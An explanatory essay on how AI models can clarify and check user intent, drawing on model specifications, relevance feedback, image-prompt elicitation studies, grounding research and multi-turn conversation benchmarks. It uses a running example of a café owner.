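Companies that build assistants publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. This would let them use good judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

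The revision also has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. An assistant can use such context instead of asking a question. If it remembers the café owner's promise to her staff, it doesn't need to ask about wages. After September, though, the promise will have lapsed, and an assistant that still relies on it will be misled.

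The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model what to do when the user's intention was unclear. It was to give a robust answer or a safe guess where possible, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. Agents were to be more cautious and limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This is close to what the value-of-information formula recommends. The current version probably keeps the same approach. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar to its predecessor in both philosophy and practice. According to OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision changes the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, which matters most for agents.

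Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the argument rewritten. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

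Both companies take a position between those of Ross and Wilson. They want models to look past the wording, as Ross did, but not to interview the user before every answer. They differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's 2025 wording ties caution to how serious a mistake would be, whereas Anthropic says more about the limits of interpretation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude notices others. The user presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out the other bugs, but it need not fix them and can leave that decision to the user.

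Neither company gives its models a figure for how sure they should be before they act, and the examples may not make up for this. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The café owner's spreadsheet formula is a difficult case because nothing in her request suggests that anything is missing.

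## Showing examples and learning from the user's reactions

A user who can't answer questions about what she wants may still recognise it when she sees it. In the 1970s Robert Oddy, later one of Belkin's co-authors, built a document search program around this ability, called THOMAS, which did not require users to formulate a query. According to Belkin and colleagues, THOMAS stored its collection as a network that linked associated documents, authors and subjects. During a session it showed the user documents from one region of the network. When the user reacted to a document or its description, the program adjusted the region and chose another document from it.

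Suppose a user accepts a paper on hospital infections but rejects "surgery", one of its subject headings. A program of this kind can move away from surgery while staying close to the paper's other subjects and its author. Oddy claimed only that the region might contain documents meeting the user's need, not that it represented the need. In *PThomas*, Oddy and Balakrishnan later described a version for a massively parallel computer.

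Reacting to a picture is easier than describing one because people only have to compare it with what they had in mind, or with the picture next to it. They don't have to decide which of its features matter and find words for them. Specialist vocabulary also makes describing harder. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) interviewed artists and hobbyists for *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*. One of them didn't understand half the terms in an image tool and said, "I just type in the box that looks like it's for typing."

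People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a study in which people read descriptions of emails and decided whether they would want AI help drafting them. They ranked urgency as the most important of four attributes, but it barely affected their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write. An assistant that had asked these people what mattered to them would therefore have got the wrong answer. The emails were hypothetical, though, so people may choose differently with real ones.

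### Rocchio's formula

Joseph Rocchio, working at Harvard in the 1960s, wrote down the standard formula for relevance feedback:

new request = α × old request + β × average of accepted items − γ × average of rejected items

Each request or item is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Suppose the café owner asks for a "firm" letter to a customer who hasn't paid for catering. The assistant keeps track of whether a letter is firm, whether it mentions legal action and whether it is friendly, so her request is (1, 0, 0). She likes a firm draft that threatens court, which is (1, 1, 0), and rejects a firm but friendly one, which is (1, 0, 1). With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, the new weights are:

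firm: 1 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = 1.6

legal: 0 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.15 × 0 = 0.75

friendly: 0 + 0.75 × 0 − 0.15 × 1 = −0.15

The request now includes "legal", though she never mentioned it. The assistant can rank possible letters by adding up the weights of each letter's features. Under her original request, every firm letter scored 1. Now a firm letter that threatens court scores 2.35, a plain firm one scores 1.6, and a firm, friendly one scores 1.45.

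The formula's update may be wrong. The two drafts differed in two ways, and she may have disliked only the friendliness, yet the formula changes the weight for "legal" five times as much as the weight for "friendly". If the assistant follows its new ranking and next shows her two letters that both threaten court, she may pick the shorter one. The request then becomes (2.2, 1.35, −0.15). The weight for "legal" has nearly doubled, although she had no chance to choose a letter without a threat of court, and she may now think that such letters always mention it. If an offer to accept instalments would serve her best, her reactions to these drafts cannot add it, because none of them contains such an offer.

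Belkin and colleagues accepted that relevance feedback improves search results, but thought the gains were marginal. They objected that best-match search treats the request as a sketch of the ideal document, and the same objection applies to learning from reactions to examples. But it matters little when the café owner wants a letter, because she does need a document with particular features.

### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

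This method has a new use in image generation, because people often know what picture they want but not which words will produce it. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) presents a system called APPO. The user types a short prompt that names the objects the picture must contain. A language model writes nine variations of the prompt, the image generator draws them, and the user clicks on the pictures that come closest to what they have in mind.

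In the next round, APPO keeps the prompts behind the chosen pictures and divides the remaining places equally between two methods, alignment and expansion. If the user chose three pictures, each method supplies three new prompts. In alignment, a language model describes how the chosen prompts differ from the rejected ones and rewrites rejected prompts accordingly, which is roughly Rocchio's step done in words. In expansion, the model combines parts of the chosen prompts and then alters them, to explore pictures the user hasn't seen. A final check restores any object from the original prompt that is missing from the new ones.

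Sixteen people compared APPO with three other systems: PromptCharm, an interface for refining prompts by hand; DSPy, which revised prompts in response to written comments; and a system that asked clarifying questions. Each person used each system twice, once to copy a given picture and once to make a picture of their own. With APPO, they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for PromptCharm. DSPy took about as many rounds as APPO but more time. The system that asked clarifying questions also took longer than APPO, and some people thought it asked too many. Participants reported less mental effort with APPO but felt less able to express themselves.

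These results don't isolate the benefit of clicking over writing. With DSPy and the clarifying questions, the nine pictures came from paraphrases of a single prompt, so people probably had less variety to choose from. The recorded times also leave out the wait for images, about 20 seconds for each batch of nine. Participants decided when to stop, so some may have stopped sooner because they accepted a worse result, although participants generally rated their APPO results at least as highly as those from the other methods.

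### Contrasting drafts

The same approach works for text, though a draft takes longer to judge than a picture. *DiscoverLLM* describes a user who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone". If the assistant asks what kind, he can't say. He finds an emotional draft too much and a toned-down version too distant. He realises only after several more turns that he wants to reveal something personal while keeping the emotion restrained. He might have realised this sooner if he had seen both drafts side by side.

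The assistant trained in *DiscoverLLM* offers options when the user seems unsure and works on a single draft once the user's wishes become clearer. In one simulated conversation, the user asked for a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the chief executive, but was vague about the setting. The original model kept revising minor details, whereas the trained model offered three distinct versions. From these, the user worked out that the story should have a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

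In creative writing, the best trained model scored 45.2% on a measure of how many of the simulated users' unformed wishes emerged. Without that training, the same base model scored 39.0% when instructed to help users explore. Another base model responded to those instructions mainly by asking clarifying questions, and did slightly worse than with no instructions. But the researchers had designed the simulated users to be unable to answer broad questions about wishes they hadn't yet formed, so this only confirms that such questions fail with users who can't answer them.

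The results with real people were less clear. The researchers randomly assigned 75 people to the trained model, the base model, or the base model with instructions. In the trained model's group, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the base model and 72% for the base model with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25. The trained model's users were also satisfied earlier, by the third turn, but some found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

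For longer tasks, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the assistant show the user rough drafts before doing most of the work. Someone who wants a literature review could first see an outline and a sample paragraph, then remove a theme or star the papers that matter most. The assistant could add comments where it is unsure. Reviewing the drafts takes the user a few minutes and may keep the assistant from writing twenty pages on the wrong theme.

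### Why the search sometimes fails

Participants got a satisfactory picture within ten rounds in 30 of the 32 trials with APPO. In one of the two failures, the participant wanted a particular monster but couldn't remember its name, so he described a big creature with a long, coiled body, sharp teeth and scary eyes. APPO produced several kinds of fantasy creature, but never the one he meant, Jörmungandr, the giant serpent of Norse myth. An assistant that recognised this as a tip-of-the-tongue search could have suggested the name first and left the style of the picture for later.

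Li and colleagues assumed that users would name the essential objects at the start, and they acknowledge that APPO has difficulty recovering one that is missing. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier method that learns from choices between two images, but its test could not have revealed this problem because the researchers took both the prompts and the target from the same fixed list. Outside such a test, users need a way to say that none of the candidates will do, and the assistant should then ask what is missing.

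The other unsuccessful participant wanted many features in one picture. This person found a promising image early but also selected others with extra features, hoping to combine them later. Those images contained unwanted features too, and APPO couldn't identify which parts had prompted the selections. The café owner would have the same trouble if she could only accept or reject whole letters. Letting her cross out the sentence about court and keep the rest would be better. *OOPrompt* (2026) describes another prompting tool. One person who tested it said, "Users may not know what they want, but know what they don't", and testers asked for a way to exclude features.

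A search can also get stuck near its first proposals. Li and colleagues tested this with simulated users who preferred whichever image was most like a hidden target. They measured how much each version of APPO improved on paraphrasing the first prompt.

| Version of APPO | Improvement | When progress stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Without expansion | 9.4% | After about 6–8 rounds |
| Without alignment | 9.9% | After about 6–8 rounds |
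| Expansion that doesn't adapt | 14.7% | After about 10 rounds |
| Full system | 19.6% | Still improving |

The full system is supposed to make bigger changes during expansion when the aligned prompts have become very similar to the chosen ones. The formula in the published pseudocode makes the smallest changes in that case, so developers should follow the description here instead. Text assistants can get stuck too. In the *DiscoverLLM* tests, the base model produced a single draft on every turn in 91% of three-turn sequences and hardly ever went back to offering alternatives.

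Li and colleagues also warn that people's preferences may change during a session, and suggest giving recent reactions more weight than old ones. This may seldom matter in short tasks, since only four of the 75 conversations in the *DiscoverLLM* study contained a genuine reversal. But reversals could also have been rare because people had stopped looking for alternatives.

### Choosing what to show

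A set of candidates is useful if people who want different things would choose differently. Suppose the café owner may or may not want to mention court, and may want a short or a detailed letter, with all four combinations equally likely. The assistant could show her a short letter that threatens court and a detailed one that doesn't. If she wants a short letter without the threat, or a detailed one with it, each draft is half right and she is equally likely to pick either. So if she picks the short letter, the assistant can be only 75% sure that she wants to mention court.

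The assistant learns more from two short letters that differ only in the sentence about court. Her choice settles that question, and a second pair can settle the length. In information theory terms, the assistant started with two bits of uncertainty, or two yes-or-no questions where yes and no are equally likely. The mixed pair removes half a bit, and the matched pair removes one. Showing all four combinations would remove both bits at once, but she would have to read four letters.

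Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a system that shows matched examples. To decide which feature to vary next, it has a language model imagine complete pictures that fit what the user has said so far. It then scores each undecided feature:

score = importance of the feature × uncertainty about it

The uncertainty is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of imagined pictures with each value of the feature. In the letter example, suppose half of the imagined letters mention court, half use the customer's first name and 95% are firm. The uncertainties are then 1, 1 and 0.29 bits. If the assistant gives court and firmness an importance of 3 and the greeting 0.5, multiplying importance by uncertainty gives scores of 3 for court, 0.86 for firmness and 0.5 for the greeting. The assistant should therefore show her the two versions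 of the sentence about court. To isolate the chosen feature, the image system changes only the relevant part of the prompt and keeps the generator's random starting point the same. It also offers an "Other" option, where the user can type something else.

The researchers gave 128 people a design task, such as a logo or a dream bedroom. Half used this system, and half wrote and revised their own prompts. The first group rated the match between their ideas and the results 19.8% higher, at 21.84 points against 18.23. These scores add up four seven-point scales, so the average difference was about 0.9 points per scale. Participants rated the tool they had used, including how well it helped them communicate, and no independent judge compared the pictures with what they had wanted. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

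Participants rated 53% of the system's questions as useful. They chose "Other" in only 31 of 676 answers, and 46 of the 64 people never chose it. Perhaps the options usually included what they wanted, or perhaps typing an answer was too much trouble. In the second case, some people accepted the nearest option and the system treated it as their real preference.

In tests with simulated users on professional design tasks, asking the user questions helped more than choosing those questions carefully. On one measure of similarity to the intended image, the original prompts scored 0.471 and automatically rewritten prompts scored 0.513. The score reached 0.596 when a language model chose the questions itself, and 0.613 when the system used the formula to choose them. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without the formula.

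Matched pairs require the assistant to know already which features might matter. Two drafts that differed only in length would not have helped the man who wanted the restrained essay. When the assistant doesn't know what is undecided, it makes sense to start with candidates that differ widely, as APPO does, and then use matched ones to find out the reason for the user's first choice. Whatever is already settled should stay the same in every candidate. The *DiscoverLLM* model did relatively badly on technical articles partly because it varied the structure, which such articles largely share. Systems can also learn from earlier users which alternatives are worth showing. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used human raters' choices to identify types of preference and train an agent that suggests a varied set of expanded prompts.

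### When to show and when to ask

Examples are better than questions when the user can judge the result quickly but would struggle to describe it, as with tone, style or layout. They must also take little effort to produce. People can compare nine small pictures at a glance, but for text, two or three short drafts are probably enough.

Questions work better than examples for facts that only the user knows. The assistant can't learn how much the customer owes the café owner, or since when, by asking the owner to choose between drafts. Pranav M R and colleagues, who trained an assistant to ask for missing details of a picture, suggest that their method and APPO's could complement each other, because APPO depends on the user having named the essentials. Nobody has yet tested the combination.

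Examples also don't help if the user can't tell what makes one better. The woman who feels the room spin can't tell which condition she has from two descriptions of treatment. The café owner can tell which letter sounds right, but not which one will get her paid. The assistant should therefore ask whether she wants to keep this customer before it drafts anything. If she does, it can leave out the threat of court and show her two letters that differ only in whether they offer instalments.

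*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that makes this choice in every round. It can ask a question, show a draft, or accept the latest draft as final. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply and, if it expects her to be dissatisfied, revises the draft privately, up to a fixed number of times. This could spare the café owner a letter that ignores something she has already said. But the prediction contains no new information about her, so if she hasn't said whether she would accept instalments, the assistant still has to ask her or show her a letter that offers them.

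## Checking an interpretation and correcting a wrong one

An assistant can ask sensible questions and show good drafts but still misread what the user tells it. People misread each other too, and in 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the term "grounding" to describe how they catch it. In their account, speakers don't assume that a listener has understood them. They look for evidence, such as a nod, an "uh-huh" or a reply that would make no sense if the listener had missed the point. They want more evidence when more depends on being understood, so a nod is enough after a remark about the weather, but someone who dictates a phone number wants to hear it read back.

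### Four chances to check

An assistant can check its interpretation of a request before it starts, as it starts, partway through or at the end. The later it checks, the more work it may have to throw away.

The easiest way to check an interpretation is to restate the request in a sentence, using different words from the user's. When the café owner asks for the total of column C for cake, the assistant could reply, "You want to know how much customers spend on cake, before costs." She can correct this if it is wrong. If the assistant only repeated her own words, she would agree even if it had misunderstood her. Librarians seem to restate requests rarely; only 10% of them did so in the Texas A&M library chats.

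The assistant can also state an assumption and start work, so that the user needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong. In a study by Shome and colleagues, one participant asked an agent for slides about bats, got many photographs with little text, and complained, "It thinks I'm an expert at bats". A line such as "I'm assuming you know the subject and only need pictures to talk over" would probably have exposed the mistake before the agent made any slides. But an assistant can state only the assumptions it has noticed. Another participant said of gaps that neither side notices, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

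Delivering a small part first can reveal such gaps. Before costing the whole menu, the assistant could cost one dish and show the café owner the result. It should choose a dish likely to expose a misreading, such as a sandwich that staff make to order. She would learn very little from the costing of bottled water, which involves no recipe and hardly any work.

The assistant's last chance to catch a misreading is to ask at the end whether the result meets the need. In the library chats, half of the librarians who had clarified the question also closed with something like "Does this answer your question?" By then a misreading may have spoiled the whole job, and repairing it can be slow. One of Shome's participants felt that the agent took longer to remove a block of text from a slide than to create the other seven slides. Several others thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask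 for changes. The assistant can also close by asking what the user will do next. If it asks the café owner which cakes she will stop baking, she may notice that she can't decide from total sales.

### Checks before the work and during it

In the library chats, librarians did more than half of their clarifying before they searched, while users mostly clarified after the search had started.

Before the work starts, users can only compare the assistant's words with what they have in mind, which is enough to catch a wrong name or subject. But the library user who typed "diving" for "driving" might well have missed the error in a restatement that repeated it, whereas an answer about scuba lessons made it obvious. People also remember a requirement they forgot to mention when they see a result that doesn't meet it.

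Waiting for results wastes a lot of work if the misreading affects everything that follows. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly missing information loses its value in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks for AI agents, then supplied it at different points. They expressed each point as a percentage of the steps the agent needed with full instructions. The table shows the results for a set of short tasks that use software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

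| When the agent got the missing information | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

In the paper's table, information about the goal and information about the data source both lost about three-quarters of their value when provided 30% of the way through the work instead of 10%. The benefit of knowing the goal fell from 38 points to 10, and that of knowing the data source fell from 13 points to 3. The delay mattered more for the goal because knowing it early helped more. The paper distinguishes between the two more sharply than the table supports, concluding that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work, while information about the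 data source stays useful until about halfway. The samples are also small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

A late correction is sometimes worth making. In a set of coding tasks, the agent succeeded 68% of the time when it was told about a missing constraint after 90% of the steps, and 56% of the time when it was never told. An agent can often change finished code to satisfy a new rule, but most of a report on the wrong subject has to be thrown away.

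On their own, the agents asked late or not at all. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with something missing. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### How seldom chatbots check

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for grounding in real conversations with chatbots. They took English chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant for another. GPT-4o-mini labelled the function of each turn, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

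| Share of that speaker's turns | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant says more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User rephrases the request | 5% | 4% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

The paper reports that language models are a third as likely as humans to start a clarification, but the humans in this comparison are the chatbots' users. People who played the assistant clarified as rarely as the chatbots did, perhaps because their tasks were narrower. The chatbots differed more from these people in how much they said, tending to cover several possible meanings in one long answer and leave the user to sort it out. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots, compared with 1.7 times as many when the assistant was a person.

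Misunderstandings tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of users rephrased or corrected something at the first opportunity, and those who had just done so had a 30% chance of doing it again on the next turn. An early misreading may cause later ones, but some requests are hard to explain, which would produce the same pattern.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved correctly 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. The 2% figure is somewhat harsh on the models. One request counted as needing a follow-up question was for a blog name of at most five characters, and most people would be happy to get a few suggestions straight away. The model clearly should ask about "I need to remove a heart", which could refer to surgery, a photo or a tattoo.

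### Answering before the request is complete

A model that doesn't check may settle on an interpretation before the user has finished explaining. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems.

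One maths problem asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Suppose the user mentions the melting only after the model has answered "3 hours". The model may try to patch that answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2. But snowballs keep melting while Jay replaces them. Starting again gives the right answer of 5 hours, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

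Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths. Models that got all the pieces in one message scored about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so rewording wasn't the main cause. Results also became much less predictable, with a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differing by about 50 points on average.

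In the maths and coding tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, because problems with more pieces are probably harder and are also the ones where an answer to the first message falls in the first fifth. Such an answer comes an eighth of the way through an eight-piece problem but a third of the way through a three-piece one. Early answers still seem to cause trouble, because models kept building on them. By the end of a conversation, answers were 20 to 300% longer than when the model received all the information at once.

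The researchers also tried repeating all the details in a final message, which raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77. When the same details came in a single opening message, it scored 91. The 14-point gap suggests that the model's earlier wrong answers were still influencing it. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said and take it to a new conversation. Few people will think of this, so an assistant that learns it has misread a request should write the summary itself, let the user correct it, and work from that instead of its old answer.

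The simulated users never gave up and always supplied every detail eventually, so real conversations could go worse, as the researchers expect. But real users can also give several details at once.

### Results for models from 2026

Newer models handle late details better in some kinds of work. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested nine models on conversations in which the user adds details, changes them or moves to a related task. The final request is always the same as in the original one-message version. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy.

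| How the final request came about | Maths | Database queries | Search | Fixing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| User added details twice | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| User changed details twice | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| User switched task twice | 88% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All of these | 81% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Adding details lowered GPT 5.5's scores by only three or four points in maths and database queries, far less than GPT-4.1 lost in 2025. But this test is easier, because the details come in two additions instead of as many pieces as possible. The large drop in search shows that the problem remains, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 100 search questions. Switching tasks lowered scores in maths and database queries more than adding details did. With all the changes combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell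 from 98% to 82% in maths and from 51% to 40% in search.

After each message in the maths conversations, the researchers also asked GPT 5.1 to write down what the user now wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added details twice, but only 82% of the time when the user had switched tasks twice. If an assistant showed users this statement after a change of task, they could correct any mistakes in it.

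Models can still make mistakes when the request is stated correctly. When the researchers restated the true request at every turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in eight models, which did worse even with the true final request than when that request was the only message. Part of the difficulty is therefore acting on the request while outdated instructions are still in the conversation.

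Another approach doesn't show the user the restatement. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes a "mediator" that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the assistant acts on them, and reports a significant improvement. Users don't see the rewritten instructions, though, so they can't correct them.

Some of the losses in such tests may have little to do with conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems on 750 questions that require several facts. For some systems, much of the loss came from rewording the question as clues, even when all the clues arrived together. In tests that use real people's questions, scores may also fall because the later questions are harder. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the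 first question to 59.0 on the second.

### When the user agrees to a wrong restatement

All these checks depend on the user noticing a mistake. A user who lacks the words for what she wants may agree to a restatement because it sounds more expert than her own version. If the assistant tells the café owner, "You want to track the performance of your cake category", she may well say yes, even though the formula won't show whether cake makes money.

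People readily adopt a computer's wording. In experiments that Brennan describes, users typed questions to a database, such as what college someone attended. Sometimes the system asked, "by college, do you mean school?" After saying yes, users adopted the system's word 94% of the time at the next opportunity. When the system simply used "school" in its answer, they adopted it 37% of the time. This did no harm here because the two words meant the same thing, but when a user repeats an assistant's phrase, the assistant can't treat that as fresh evidence that it has understood her.

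Answering questions may also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone got one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. Those who answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones.

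They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it was close to something the assistant had asked about. For the lock, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install it or have someone else do it. A recommendation could then fit the user's answer but miss the requirement to have the lock fitted within a week. A restatement should therefore include the user's fixed requirements as well as their latest answer.

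The study doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation. The researchers encouraged participants to treat each scenario as their own decision, but the requirements weren't their own, so they may have checked less carefully than they would for a real purchase. Still, errors were hard to spot even with the requirements written down. In a pilot, only 6 of 21 people identified a broken requirement.

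A user's "yes" can be weak evidence that the assistant has understood. Suppose the assistant's restatement is right 70% of the time, and 60% of users can't tell a right restatement from a wrong one and agree to either. Everyone who sees a right restatement says yes (70% of all users), as do 60% of those who see a wrong one (another 18%). Of every 88 users who say yes, 18 are agreeing to a mistake, so a "yes" raises the chance that the assistant is right only from 70% to about 80%.

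The assistant could offer two readings instead: "Do you want to know what customers spend on cake, or what's left after you've paid for the ingredients?" The café owner can't just agree to this, and the contrast may show her a difference she hadn't considered. But if the 60% who can't tell pick at random, 30% of all users will choose wrongly, which is worse than the 18% who agreed to a mistake before. The question therefore needs a third option, "I'm not sure", so that the assistant knows when to try another kind of check.

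The assistant can then test its interpretation on a real case. It adds up last Saturday's cake sales, gets £212, and asks, "Would this number have told you whether the cakes made money?" She can see that it wouldn't, because it leaves out the cost of the butter, flour and cream. This takes a little more work than a restatement, but she can judge it from what she knows about running a café.

Zheng and colleagues tested questions about preferences, not restatements, so their results are a reason to distrust a bare "yes" but don't show which alternative catches the most mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving people deliberately wrong restatements and counting how many they catch when they can only say yes or no, when they choose between two readings, and when they see a real case. The participants would need to bring their own problems that they struggle to describe, since a written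 list of requirements would let them check each restatement against it, and the café owner has no such list.

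## How an assistant's framing can shape an unsettled goal

The café owner knew what she wanted to find out, so she could tell that last Saturday's cake sales total of £212 didn't answer her question. Suppose that a year later, the café pays its bills and she asks the assistant, "What should I do with the café next?" She might open a second branch, close on Mondays to see more of her children, or sell the business in a few years. She has thought about each idea for a few minutes and chosen none. The assistant can't discover which one she wants, however carefully it checks, because she hasn't decided. What it asks and shows her may influence her decision.

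### Preferences that form while someone is asking

Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while someone is asking about it, so that the way of asking affects the answer. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the experiments behind this idea. One took place on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where people considered two bets. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Their average winnings are the same:

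safe bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips

long shot: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when the experimenters asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that people look mainly at the chances of winning and losing when they choose, but when they name a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down enough.

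Economists tried hard to eliminate this result. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws and designed a study to remove them, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent, but someone deciding whether to open a second café doesn't get that kind of practice.

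The same thing happens with more serious choices. In another study, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their figures implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. So an assistant could ask the café owner whether she would rather have a second branch or Mondays off, or it could ask how much profit she would give up for the Mondays. Neither question is a biased version of the other, but she may favour the Mondays when asked the first and the branch when asked the second.

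Slovic applies this account to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgery, so it doesn't cover everything an assistant might ask about. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that factual questions, unlike other questions, have a true answer for each person, at least in theory. The amount the café owner owes on her loan is a fact before anybody asks about it, and the assistant can try to get it right, but there may not yet be a fact about whether she wants a bigger business.

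### Goals that form during a search

Library researchers reached a similar view by following people through whole projects rather than single questions. Kuhlthau's *Inside the Search Process* (1991) describes six stages. People recognise that they need information, select a general topic, and explore it. They then formulate a focus, which is their own angle on the topic, collect material on it, and present or use what they have found. Doubt and confusion often grow during exploration and ease once the focus forms. The focus comes from what people read along the way, so they couldn't have stated it at the start.

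Kuhlthau developed the stages from the journals and search logs of 26 able high school students and from interviews with six of them. She then surveyed 385 library users at 21 sites at the beginning, middle and end of their searches. Even at the end, only half made a focused statement of their topic. Most respondents were students with assigned papers, and some may not have needed a focus or may have found one while writing. But the result is a reason not to assume that a user who has been working on something for weeks has a goal.

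People's descriptions of their task don't reveal much either. At every stage, most of Kuhlthau's users described the task as gathering information or finishing. If the café owner asks for "everything I need to know about opening a second branch", she may have already decided to open it, or she may still be deciding. Her confidence is also an unreliable sign. In a study of 90 high school papers, teachers judged papers slightly more focused when the students' confidence had grown more, but that growth accounted for only about 5% of the variation in focus.

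Kuhlthau thought that some habits, such as taking detailed notes too early, could cut exploration short. An assistant can cut it much shorter by replying to the café owner's first message with a twelve-page plan for the second branch. Good help may make her less sure at first. Rutgers' *Information Search Process*, a later summary of Kuhlthau's work, states that information commonly increases uncertainty early in a search. A user who leaves the first conversation with more doubts may have made progress, though she might give the conversation a low rating.

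### Why "recovering intent" is the wrong description

Many designers of assistants assume that the user has a complete intention but has stated only part of it. Pranav M R and colleagues, for example, trained an assistant using full descriptions of images from which they had removed some details. They rewarded it for the share of the missing details it recovered from a simulated user who had the full description. This approach makes sense for a person who has a picture in mind.

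The café owner has no full description of her goal for the assistant to recover. The simulated user also had instructions to give only answers that the description clearly supported, so it could never adopt an idea just because the assistant had mentioned it, but a real person can. If the assistant asks the café owner whether she has considered a franchise and she warms to the idea, someone reading the transcript might conclude that the assistant had uncovered a hidden wish.

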